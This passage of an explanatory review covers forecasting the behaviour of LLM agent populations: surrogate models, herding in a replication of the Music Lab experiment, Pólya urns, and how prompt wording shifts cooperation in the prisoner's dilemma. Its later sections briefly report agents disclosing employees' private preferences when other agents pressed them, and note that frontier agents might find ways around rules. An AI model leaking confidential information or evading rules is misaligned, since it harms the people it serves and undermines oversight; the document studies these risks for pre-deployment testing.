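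In general, the allowed error in each probability is the target error divided by the square root of the number of decisions. The last column of the table below shows how many queries would reduce the standard error of one measured probability to that level.

| Group | Decisions | Allowed error in each probability (percentage points) | Queries per probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 agents for 8 rounds | 256 | 0.3 | about 26,000 |
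| 1,000 agents for 100 rounds | 100,000 | 0.016 | about 10 million |

If forecasts really needed this much accuracy, hardly anyone could make one.

### Why forecasts can be better than the guarantee

Meeting the bound is sufficient for an accurate forecast but not necessary, because the bound has to cover the worst case, in which all the errors push the group the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 independent agents whose true probability is 0.5, a surrogate that uses 0.6 for all of them forecasts a share that is 10 percentage points too high. If it uses 0.6 for half of the agents and 0.4 for the other half, the divergence is the same but the forecast is exactly right. In both cases, the bound allows an error of more than 300 percentage points, which rules nothing out because a share can't be off by more than 100.

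Baumann and Starnini's 200-query measurements, with standard errors of up to about 3.5 percentage points, were also far too imprecise for the guarantee. Errors of that size would take the bound above 100 points even if all 1,000 of their agents decided only once. Their forecasts were still mostly close, probably because the random errors partly cancelled out.

It also matters whether an error grows or shrinks once it has entered the simulation. In the earlier *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin describes this with a number L, the largest factor by which an existing error can grow in one round. If each round also adds a new error of at most ε, the error after T rounds is at most

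ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

If each round adds a new error of 1 percentage point, the total error after eight rounds is at most about 2 points when L is 0.5, 8 points when L is 1 and 49 points when L is 1.5. A forecaster can therefore tolerate much larger errors when a group tends to return to the same balance of opinion than when small differences grow each round.

The bound also doesn't show which of two surrogates will forecast better. Improving the individual predictions lowers the limit on the group error, but the actual error may still rise, because it can lie anywhere below that limit. To find out which is better, researchers have to run both surrogates and compare the results with real groups.

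### What neighbours' opinions added

Itkin ran this comparison on 9,455 of the groups El and colleagues recorded, after removing 145 with invalid or inconsistent opinions. The surrogates were simple formulas that differed in their inputs. The most basic used an agent's current opinion, its opening opinion and the round number. Others added the average opinion of the whole group, then the number and opinions of the agent's friendly and unfriendly neighbours, and then opinions from the two previous rounds.

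Itkin fitted the formulas to some questions and tested them on 18 others. One test used familiar kinds of network, and a harder one used a new kind with only friendly connections. The two tests, four language models and two types of question gave 16 settings.

Individual predictions were scored by log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the surrogate gave to what the agent actually did. Predictions based on neighbours' opinions scored better than those based on the group average in all 16 settings. On new questions, their log loss was 0.15 nats lower on average, so the surrogate typically gave the agent's actual choice about 1.16 times as much probability.

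The group forecasts improved less consistently than the individual predictions. On new questions, the average error in the share of agents holding each opinion fell by about 1.6 percentage points. When both the questions and the networks were new, the individual predictions improved almost as much as before, but the estimated group gain was 1.2 points and could have been due to chance. Giving the formulas information about personas and questions raised this gain to 1.5 points and made it statistically clear. Itkin also divided the questions between fitting and testing in five other ways. The group gain was clear in only two of these divisions on familiar networks and in none on new ones.

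Even with neighbours' opinions, the average error on new questions was still large, ranging from 6 to 24 points depending on the language model and the type of question. Most of Itkin's formulas lacked the information about personas and questions that El and colleagues used, so these figures don't show how well the original surrogate would have done.

Better individual predictions came with much worse group forecasts in one setting, which tested Llama on political statements with new questions and new networks (see table).

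| Inputs to the surrogate | Log loss for individuals (nats) | Average error in the group share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions and the round | 0.224 | 9 |
| These and the group average | 0.183 | 21 |
| These and neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 27 |
| These and two earlier rounds | 0.127 | 24 |

Itkin chose this case after seeing the results because it shows the reversal clearly, and it isn't typical. The cause is unknown. One possibility is that a surrogate that follows neighbours closely predicts most single steps well, but when it runs freely, a small early error can carry the whole group to the wrong side.

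Adding the two earlier rounds improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 settings, by an average of 0.012 nats on new questions, but had no clear effect on the group forecasts. The improvement implies that the surrogates' predictions without the earlier rounds must have been at least 0.012 nats from the truth on average, about 600 times what the guarantee allows for a group of this size.

Results were similar for newer and larger language models. Itkin fitted separate surrogates to each of 20 political and social statements for Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM-5.2. Including neighbours' opinions improved the individual predictions for Qwen 3.8 Max but made no clear difference to its group forecasts. For GLM-5.2, it made no clear difference to either.

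### An effect that did not reappear

On the same 20 statements, Itkin also tested smaller versions of Gemma and Qwen, using surrogates fitted only to other statements. Adding earlier rounds made the group forecasts worse for Gemma and better for Qwen. This does not necessarily mean that the two language models use the past differently.

Itkin then chose 24 more statements, such as whether household water bills should rise sharply above a basic allowance, and fixed the surrogates and the main comparisons before collecting any responses. The new data came from 192 groups of 16 or 64 agents. Each group started evenly split and ran for six rounds. Neither effect clearly reappeared in forecasts made from the start. The results were too uncertain to rule out either effect, but they give no good reason to expect either one on new statements.

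The way Itkin fitted the surrogates makes such an effect hard to trust anyway. The training groups ran for only three rounds, so in every training prediction the opinion from two rounds earlier was either the agent's opening opinion or a copy of it used to fill in for a round that did not exist. The data therefore could not show whether the opening opinion or the opinion from two rounds earlier mattered. These can differ once a simulation runs past the third round, so two surrogates that fit the training data equally well can give different forecasts.

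### Forecasting after three rounds

A forecaster may be able to watch a group before predicting what it will do next. Itkin tested this on the 24 statements by giving the surrogates the real opinions from the first three rounds and having them forecast rounds four to six. This time earlier opinions did help for Qwen, and the surrogate that used them had a mean squared error 12 per cent lower than the one that used only current opinions.

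A much simpler two-state model did far better. It uses only the probability that an agreeing agent will still agree in the next round and the probability that a disagreeing agent will switch to agreeing. Itkin estimated both from the group's first three rounds and ignored the network. The main comparison was with the neighbour surrogate, adjusted only by shifting its overall tendency to agree so that it fit the same three rounds.

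The table gives the typical error in the share who agree, calculated from Itkin's mean squared errors.

| Forecast of rounds four to six | Gemma (percentage points) | Qwen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| From the start, assuming nobody changes | 46 | 32 |
| From the start, neighbour surrogate | 8 | 26 |
| After three rounds, neighbour surrogate | 8 | 21 |
| After three rounds, adjusted neighbour surrogate | 6 | 19 |
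| After three rounds, assuming nobody changes again | 6 | 8 |
| After three rounds, two-state model | 7 | 6 |

For Qwen, the adjusted surrogate's mean squared error was about eleven times that of the two-state model. For Gemma, the adjusted surrogate had a slightly lower error than the two-state model, but this advantage disappeared in most of Itkin's repeated calculations of the margin of error.

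The two-state model's success does not show that networks are irrelevant. The groups had mostly settled by the third round, so even predicting no further change worked well. The neighbour surrogate also did worse than it needed to, because it learned a trend over three rounds and extended it to later ones. When Itkin held the round number at the highest value in the training data, the surrogate's error for Qwen fell from 21 to 15 points, which was still more than twice the two-state model's error.

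As with forecasts of the Austrian economy, a detailed model needs to beat a simple one that has the same information. Here the information improved the forecast more than the detail did. For Qwen, three observed rounds and two probabilities gave a much better forecast than any surrogate Itkin ran from the start. Such a forecast is useful for monitoring agents that are already running, but it can't help a company predict what a population will do before releasing it.

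### Cheap stand-ins for frontier agents

Surrogates would save the most money in simulations of frontier agents, which run on the most capable and expensive language models. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, consider it too costly to simulate a large population of these agents. They suggest that smaller language models, fine-tuned for a restricted domain, could serve as accurate proxies for the advanced ones, but they did not test this.

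A small language model can read what the agents write to one another, whereas the formulas that Itkin and El and colleagues used represent only each agent's position. It could also choose among many actions instead of two. It would cost more to run than a formula, but much less than a frontier model.

Some large simulations already replace a language model with models that need less computation. *GenWorld* (2026) describes a simulated city of more than 200,000 agents, made practical by training such models in advance to imitate a large model's decisions. Itkin describes an earlier project, Light Society, in which researchers trained small neural networks to make decisions in place of a language model. They tested these replacements in a network of 10,000 agents, varying the share of agents that used them from none to all. This is a good test because it shows directly whether the collective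 outcome changes as that share grows.

A surrogate for a language model can pass a test on individual decisions and still not be ready to simulate a group of agents. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle. At each step, every agent read a description of the others' positions and chose to advance, stay or move back. One run of 100 steps took 1,700 queries, so the team tried replacing the language model with surrogates. They fitted a separate surrogate for each of three ways of describing the positions: a numerical summary and two kinds of histogram.

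All of these surrogates predicted responses to new test situations well enough to meet the team's criteria. But the training data for both histogram surrogates did not adequately cover the situations that real groups reached, and the team stopped testing them. The training data for the numerical summary surrogate did cover those situations adequately, but the surrogate wrongly predicted that agents would keep their opinions in some situations where the language model changed its opinion. After the team corrected this, the surrogate's average predictions improved on 44 new runs, though not on every measure.

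Proxies for a frontier agent would have the same problem, because once they interact, they may reach situations missing from their training data. The builder would need to run the proxies, collect the new situations, query the frontier agent in them and retrain the proxies. The builder would also need to run small groups of real frontier agents to check whether the proxies had drifted into situations that the real agents would never reach.

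The check must also use an outcome that depends on how the agents behave. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin examined EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language models decide whether to work and how much to spend. EconAgent had reproduced Okun's law, a relationship between unemployment and economic output. Itkin found that agents with no meaningful behaviour reproduced it too, because the law followed from the simulation's accounting, so a proxy could pass that test without resembling the original agent.

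Some evidence suggests that simple surrogates still work with more capable models. El and colleagues fitted their formula to groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On political statements, it scored 82 per cent in one-step tests and 70 per cent when running freely, similar to its scores with the smaller models. But these agents only chose between two opinions and wrote short messages, with no memory of earlier rounds. A surrogate for an agent that uses tools, keeps notes and works for days would have to reproduce much more behaviour.

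Fine-tuning may also fail to give a small model the abilities of a large one. If frontier agents occasionally find a clever way to cooperate or get around a rule, a proxy that can't find it will make the population look more predictable than it is. Because the behaviour is rare, missing it could barely affect the average accuracy of individual predictions, but the behaviour could still change the outcome if other agents copy it.

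## Song recommendations in parallel populations of AI agents

A better surrogate reduces the errors in how simulated agents respond, but even a perfect one would leave some uncertainty, because identical populations with the same starting point can reach different outcomes by chance. Researchers have to run the same population several times to measure how much the outcomes vary. Three researchers did this with people and music in the 2000s, and another team repeated it with LLM agents in 2026.

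### The Music Lab

A real market has only one history, so nobody can check whether a hit song would be a hit again if the market started over. To get around this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a music website called Music Lab and divided its 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, among separate markets. All visitors saw the same 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to as many as they liked and download a song after rating it.

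The team ran two experiments, each with nine "worlds". About 1,400 people entered an independent world, where they couldn't see one another's choices. About 700 entered each of eight influence worlds, where they saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The first experiment showed the songs in random order. The second listed the most downloaded songs first, which made the influence stronger.

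The team measured a song's success by its market share, the fraction of all downloads in its world. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the difference in a song's market share over all 28 pairs of influence worlds, then averaged the result over the 48 songs. For comparison, they repeatedly split the independent world at random into two halves, each about the size of an influence world, and calculated the same difference between the halves.

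Success was more unpredictable in the influence worlds than in the independent one, especially in the second experiment. The songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly in the influence worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues concluded that no amount of knowledge about the songs or the listeners could remove this unpredictability.

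### Thirteen models and 48 new songs

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues adapted the experiment for LLM agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). They generated 48 new songs with Suno, an AI music generator, to reduce the risk that the models already knew the songs or how popular they were. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. One at a time, the agents each picked four of the 48 titles, read the lyrics without hearing the music, and decided whether to recommend each of those four songs.

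| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What each agent saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Songs in random order, without counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Songs in random order, with the number of recommendations so far |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | The same counts, with the most recommended songs first |

The team ran these 17 worlds for each of 13 language models, using 168,480 agents in total.

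Average unpredictability across the models was 0.003 without influence and 0.024 with strong influence. These numbers look small because the recommendations are spread over 48 songs, so an average song gets only about 2 per cent. Multiplying unpredictability by 24, half the number of songs, gives the share of recommendations that would have to go to different songs for one world to match another. That share was about 7 per cent for two halves of an independent world and 57 per cent for two worlds with strong influence.

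All eight worlds in a condition used the same model, songs, prompts and settings, and the same procedure for creating personas. Each world was therefore a nearly perfect simulation of the other seven. Even so, a forecaster who ran one strong-influence world to predict another would have assigned more than half of the recommendations to the wrong songs. Averaging many runs would give a better forecast, but the forecaster still could not tell which possible history would occur.

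Part of this variation might come from randomness in how a language model chooses its words. Hashemi and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 1.0 to 0.7 for the eight models that do not reason before answering. These models' unpredictability under strong influence hardly changed, going from 0.029 to 0.031. Letting agents of all 13 models read 12 songs instead of four reduced it only from 0.024 to 0.020.

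### Herding by agents and by people

Hashemi and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far the market shares in each influence world were from those the agents produced when choosing independently. On average, the divergence was about nine times as large for the models as for the people in Music Lab under weak influence, and four times as large under strong influence.

Models that reason before answering were much closer to the human figure. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model that does not reason, diverged more than eight times as far.

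The next table gives correlations for two ways of predicting a song's market share. One uses the song's appeal, measured by its share in the independent world. The other uses its share among the first 30 agents or people in an influence world to predict its share among everyone who came later in that world.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
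|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Other models, average | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Under weak influence, the first 30 agents were the better guide for 12 of the 13 models (all but GPT-5), and under strong influence they were the better guide for all 13. The first 30 people were the better guide only under strong influence. The human figures for the first 30 may be low partly because 30 people made only about 40 downloads in total, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations.

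More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter could just about be chance. More capable models were also less unpredictable, relative to their own independent worlds. With only 13 models, it is hard to separate the effects of capability and reasoning, and none was at the frontier when the study appeared. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks to decline as models improve, but warn that harder tasks and social pressure could reverse this.

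The comparison with people is only approximate, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. People listened to different songs than the agents were given, downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and chose how many to try. Separating the effect of being an AI from these differences would require running the new experiment on people.

The order of the list also complicates the comparison. In the independent world of Music Lab's second experiment, people favoured songs near the top of the list even though the order was random, while most of the models did not. Some of the apparent human herding under strong influence may therefore have been a preference for songs near the top. If so, the models' tendency to follow popularity exceeds people's by even more than the measured difference.

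An agent that can read only four of 48 songs has some reason to start with those that others recommended, so herding is not necessarily a mistake. But it makes the outcome harder to forecast, because the earliest recommendations, made when there were few or no others to follow, can have a lasting effect.

### An urn with a known rule

A model with two songs shows why an exact rule may not be enough. Each song starts with one recommendation. Each new recommendation goes to song A with a probability equal to A's current share of recommendations, and otherwise to song B. Mathematicians call this model Pólya's urn and usually describe it with coloured balls.

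The first new recommendation is equally likely to go to either song. If it goes to A, A leads by two to one, and the next one goes to A with probability 2/3. After two new recommendations, the possible scores are:

- 3 to 1, with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- 2 to 2, with probability 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3
- 1 to 3, with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

All three are equally likely, and at every later stage the possible scores are again equally likely. In the long run, A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). Even a forecaster who knows the rule exactly can do no better than guess a share of 0.5, with a typical error of 0.29.

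Now suppose the forecaster watches the first 30 new recommendations, and 24 of them go to A. A then has a = 25 recommendations and B has b = 7. A's final share now has

mean = a/(a + b) = 25/32 ≈ 0.78

standard deviation = √[ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1))] ≈ 0.07.

The probability that A ends up ahead is more than 99.9 per cent. On average, watching 30 recommendations removes 15/16 of the variance in the final share. The forecaster already had the right rule, so changing the rule could not have removed any of this variance.

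In the groups that Itkin studied, observing a few rounds also helped forecasts more than a detailed model did. Martin and colleagues call forecasting from observed rounds "peeking".

### When early leads last

In Pólya's urn, neither song is better, and the probability that the next choice is song A always equals A's current share, so the share tends to stay wherever early luck has taken it. Other populations may respond to popularity more weakly or more strongly. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews a more general model in which the probability can be any function of A's current share. The share tends to rise when the probability is higher than the share and fall when it is lower.

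One of Franchini's examples shows what a forecaster can gain from knowing the rule. Suppose each new customer looks at three earlier choices, drawn at random, and follows the majority with probability p, but otherwise chooses the other product. If p is 0.8, the market always ends up evenly split. If p is 0.9, one of the two products ends up with about 85 per cent of the market, and early choices influence which one.

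The change happens at p = 5/6, a tipping point like those for the spread of posts. A forecaster who estimates p as 0.8 when it is really 0.9 will predict the wrong kind of market. Measuring p more precisely would correct this and improve the forecast of the leading product's share. But if the two products start level, even an exact value of p would not let the forecaster predict which one will lead.

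People often respond too weakly to popularity for an inferior option to keep an early lead. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) argues that such an option can keep its lead only if each new person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its current share. Suppose only 15 per cent of people would choose an option on their own, but 95 per cent of the first few happen to choose it. If later people give equal weight to their own preferences and to popularity, 55 per cent of the next group will choose it, and its lead will shrink.

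Van de Rijt split the downloads in each Music Lab influence world into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than the earlier downloads did. He also ran a longer experiment with pairs of options, such as two pictures or two pieces of music. The option that more people chose independently eventually came out ahead in every trial, even when it started far behind.

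These results weaken the claim that social influence makes success inherently unpredictable. Some of the differences between the Music Lab worlds might have disappeared if the experiment had continued. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues) also reports an experiment in which unpredictability was not an inherent result of social influence.

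The LLM agents did not correct early leads as reliably as people did. When Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's test, some worlds moved towards the songs' independent appeal and others moved away, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Popularity among GPT-5 agents already followed appeal fairly closely, so they had less to correct than some other models. Correction might also have appeared if the runs had continued past 720 agents. Within the measured period, though, early leads were more persistent among agents than among people, so a forecaster has more reason to expect lasting differences between identical populations of agents.

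### Forecasting a distribution or a winner

A model of Pólya's urn can forecast the distribution of outcomes exactly and still predict the winner no better than a coin toss, so the two forecasts need different tests.

One way to score a distribution is to turn it into probabilities of yes-or-no events, such as song A ending up ahead. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For Pólya's urn, a forecaster who gives A a 50 per cent chance of leading scores 0.25 every time. An overconfident forecaster who says 90 per cent does better on a run where A leads, scoring 0.01, but scores 0.81 when B leads and averages 0.41 over many runs.

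Testing a forecast of a distribution therefore requires many real runs. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one history of a society of LLM agents cannot show whether a pattern is reproducible or only one of several possible outcomes. Even with eight worlds, an outcome that occurs in one world in ten has a 43 per cent chance of not appearing at all. A simulation that produces such an outcome could be right even though the researchers never observed it.

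A forecast of the winner is easier to score, by counting how often the named song wins over many worlds. This score should be compared with that of a simple rule, such as always naming the song with the greatest independent appeal, and with the best possible score. For a forecast of Pólya's urn made at the start, the best possible score is 50 per cent. A blind guess would do just as well, so this score could not show whether the forecaster knew the urn's rule.

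Martin and colleagues estimated the best achievable score for forecasts of a quantity, such as how many people share a post. They simulated each cascade 1,000 times with the same post and first user. When all posts were equally infectious, perfect knowledge of these inputs explained about 93 per cent of the variation in cascade size. When infectiousness varied by 15 per cent from post to post, it explained only 60 per cent, probably because the more infectious posts produced larger and more variable cascades. A model that explained 55 per cent of the variation would be close to the limit in the second case but far below it in the first.

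A company that plans to release AI agents can run the population many times beforehand, which nobody can do with a human market. This would let it estimate how often a bad outcome occurs, even if it can't tell whether the live population will have one. The trial population must resemble the live one in the ways that affect herding. In the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, every agent in a population used the same model, acted only once, and saw other agents' choices only as counts. Agents that run on different models, exchange arguments or change their minds could make early leads more or less persistent, so a company would have to include these features in its trials.

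## The prisoner's dilemma and the effect of wording

A company that tests its AI agents before release can use the same language model, instructions and tools that it plans to deploy. Forecasters of epidemics and economies had to write rules for how people behave, and even a good surrogate only approximates the agent it replaces. Because the company doesn't have to imitate its agents, their behaviour, usually one of the hardest inputs to get right, would seem to be exact from the start.

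Most social simulations with language models use them as stand-ins for people. Experiments on populations of AI agents are appealing in large part because they can test the agents whose own effects on society are uncertain. For example, an experimenter could make all the agents, or only a minority, more open about their plans and see whether the population ends up better off. Mathematical models can answer some of these questions with fewer resources, but they may leave out effects that appear only when many agents interact in a detailed setting.

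Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for organisations that control every agent in a system. An agent's actions depend on earlier messages and events, so testing it with one prompt at a time can't show how it will behave in a group. They recommend simulating the environment but configuring the agents exactly as the organisation will deploy them. They warn that changing the wording of a prompt or adding a tool effectively means testing a different agent.

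### The same persona in three layouts

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation, to measure how different such an agent can be. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
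|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 points each | 0 for the player, 5 for the other |
| Player defects | 5 for the player, 0 for the other | 1 point each |

Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. But over the ten rounds of this experiment, two players who always defected would score 10 points each, while two who always cooperated would score 30. The players could see the results of earlier rounds, so they could reward cooperation and punish defection.

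In the main version, both players ran on the same language model and had the same persona. The persona's instructions were to maximise their long-term payoff, study the opponent for patterns to exploit, adjust their strategy to gain an advantage, and stay competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as two sentences of prose, as a bulleted list and as a small table, and ran 30 games with each format.

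OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the prose persona and 23.0 per cent with the bulleted list. The average score per round was about 1.5 points lower with the list. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop in cooperation runs from 62 to 88 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The list and the table both make staying competitive a separate instruction, in almost the same words, while the prose does not. The separate instruction might have made agents given the list more aggressive, but agents given the table cooperated 97.0 per cent of the time. It is hard to see how anyone reading the three versions could have guessed that the list would give a different result from the other two.

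One rule of the simulation could have exaggerated the effect. If the program could not read an agent's answer after one retry, it recorded a defection, so a layout that produced more unreadable answers would have made the agents look less cooperative than they were.

Other changes to the prompt mattered less. Describing the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, instead of using the standard terms, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds (as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics) shifted it by at most 6 points. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest shift from changing this format was 14 points. That was not statistically significant, but 30 games per version are too few to rule out an effect.

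Translating a game can also change how agents play it. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that agents often reversed their behaviour when the same game was translated from English to Vietnamese. According to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), earlier studies found that linguistic framing sometimes made as much difference as the choice of model.

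### From one agent to two

Studying one agent at a time might reveal these effects with less effort, so Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one, called tit-for-tat, cooperated first and then copied its opponent's previous move. For each rewrite of the persona, they measured how much the model's cooperation changed against each program and averaged the sizes of the four changes.

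For GPT-5.2, replacing prose with bullets changed cooperation by an average of 27.1 percentage points against the programs, and by 75.2 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. The table gives the results for all four models.

| Model | Prose to bullets, against programs | Prose to bullets, between two agents | Prose to table, against programs | Prose to table, between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
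| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction between agents increased the effect of changing the persona from prose to bullets for three models and reduced it for DeepSeek V3.2. For GPT-5.2, interaction almost eliminated the very large effect of changing the persona from prose to a table. Testing one agent against the programs therefore gave neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much the wording would matter between two agents. For example, testing Gemini only against the programs would have shown an effect of 7 points, which a researcher might have ignored.

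A simple model shows how interaction can make an effect larger. Suppose an agent copies the other player's previous move, but also has a probability e of defecting unprovoked in each round. Against a program that always cooperates, it cooperates with probability 1 − e. When two such agents play each other, every defection provokes another, and the probability that an agent cooperates in round t is

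(1 − e)^t.

If a new wording raises e from 0.01 to 0.1, cooperation with the program falls by 9 points, from 99 to 90 per cent. The same rise in e lowers average cooperation between two agents over ten rounds by 36 points, from 95 to 59 per cent.

Interaction can also hide an effect. Suppose an agent always cooperates with one wording and plays tit-for-tat with another. Against the four programs, the wording would change its cooperation by an average of about 34 points, because the tit-for-tat agent retaliates against the programs that defect. But two tit-for-tat agents cooperate in every round, just like two agents that always cooperate, because neither defects first. As with the averaged response curves in Baumann and Starnini's cascades, an error matters only in the situations that the agents reach.

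Neither mechanism is an established explanation of the results for these four models. The comparison is also flawed because the prompt described the opponent as a fixed policy in one case and as another model with the same kind of prompt in the other. Small changes in wording had large effects, so this difference could account for some of the gap between the two cases.

### A hundred agents on a social network

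Ye and colleagues ran a second experiment to see whether wording also affects larger groups. They simulated 100 agents discussing whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. Each agent held one of five fixed positions, from strong opposition to strong support, and had about eight contacts on average. In each of 15 rounds, randomly selected agents saw up to five recent posts from their contacts and chose whether to post, repost, reply or stay silent.

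The team tested whether the agents formed an echo chamber, in which they mostly interact with others who share their position. The measure was assortativity, which is 0 if agents interact with their own side as often as they would by chance and 1 if they interact only with their own side. The team then rewrote each agent's profile from a bulleted list into prose without changing the facts.

GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action with both versions of the profiles 99.7 per cent of the time, but the same target only 55 per cent of the time. The second figure somewhat exaggerates the change, since cases in which an agent had no target in either version also count as disagreement. With the prose profiles, agents interacted more with other groups, and assortativity was 0.194 lower by the last round. Checking only whether the agents posted, replied or stayed silent would have missed almost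 all of this effect.

The direction of the effect depended on the model. Prose profiles reduced the share of interactions within the same group by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 but raised it by 7 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Even a forecast of only whether prose profiles would bring the groups together could therefore be right for one model and wrong for another.

Assortativity also depended on the rules of the simulation. Raising the probability that an agent was active in a round from 0.3 to 0.5 increased assortativity for all four models, by 0.07 to 0.11. Letting agents remember four rounds instead of two increased it for every model except GPT-5.2. Doubling the number of posts in the feed had little effect for any model.

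These results concern only who interacts with whom. Ye and colleagues kept the agents' positions fixed, so the experiment can't show whether wording would also change how opinions develop. They also didn't establish that the changes in agents' choice of targets caused the changes in the network.

### Settings that a forecaster has to copy

Wording, memory format and activation rules are inputs, like the share of similar neighbours that agents want in Schelling's model. A forecast requires either the values these inputs will have in deployment or a demonstration that they don't affect the result. Modellers easily overlook them because they look like software details, and a paper may describe the agents' goals without giving the exact prompt.

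A company that controls all its agents can copy most of these settings directly, an advantage over simulating people. But the simulation must include the text that the agents will receive in use, such as the operator's rules about what to keep private. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated an office in which AI agents divided up work for their employees. Two employees had said in private messages that they wanted to avoid a certain colleague, and other agents pressed these employees' agents to explain which tasks they wanted. The preference was disclosed by 71 per cent of the agents with no confidentiality instruction, 29 per cent with a moderate one and 1 per cent with a strong one.

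Copying the settings is much harder when many people write their own instructions. Suppose half the GPT-5.2 agents in a population have the prose persona and half have the bulleted one, and they play the ten-round game in random pairs. About a quarter of the pairs would have two prose personas, a quarter would have two bulleted ones, and half would have one of each. Ye and colleagues did not test mixed pairs, so their results imply only that overall cooperation would be between 30 and 80 per cent. A better forecast would require running the mixed pairs and knowing how common each persona was.

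The settings can also change after the test. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) studied how rules for allocating losses affected groups of three agents, using seven versions of language models. It warns that newer versions may behave differently, so any safety certificate based on such a test must require retesting. A forecast for a population of agents is likewise valid only for a limited time, possibly only until the next model update.

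Reid and colleagues suggest using a safety factor, as engineers do, to allow for differences between a simulation and the real system. If a failure occurs in a proportion p of simulated runs, the organisation plans for a failure rate of p × n, choosing a larger n when it has less confidence in the simulation. For example, if p is 2 per cent and n is 5, it plans for a failure rate of 10 per cent.

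The prisoner's dilemma shows how hard it can be to choose the safety factor n. If defection counts as a failure, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 1.8 per cent with prose and 77 per cent with bullets, so a tester who used prose when the real prompt used bullets would have needed an n of 43. No factor helps if the simulation never produces the failure, because zero times n is still zero. Since a few dozen runs can miss a rare failure, Reid and colleagues recommend provoking such failures, for example by adding a malfunctioning agent or interrupting communication.

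### What a robustness audit can establish

A more direct approach is to vary the settings and see whether the conclusion still holds. Ye and colleagues call this a robustness audit and propose a procedure for it. Researchers first state the claim they want to make and list the settings that might affect it. Before looking at any results, they choose which settings to vary and how much the outcome may change before the claim fails. They then run the variations and limit the claim to what the results support.

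An audit can end in one of four verdicts:

- Robust: the claim holds for every variation tested.
- Scope-limited: it holds only under some of the real conditions it was meant to cover, such as in networks with few links between opposing groups.
- Implementation-sensitive: it depends on a choice with no counterpart in the phenomenon, such as the layout of a persona.
- Inconclusive: the tests were too few or too imprecise.

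The claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably in the ten-round game was implementation-sensitive. The claim that the social network formed an echo chamber was inconclusive. Assortativity changed, but nobody had specified how high it had to be for the network to count as an echo chamber.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier position paper by the same team, argues, much as Taillandier and colleagues do, that stronger claims need stronger evidence. Claims about the effects of a policy require the most thorough audit, because people may treat them as forecasts. This is close to the usual advice that forecasts need more accurate inputs, but it is easier to apply, because a modeller who doesn't know how accurate an input is can still test whether changing it changes the conclusion.

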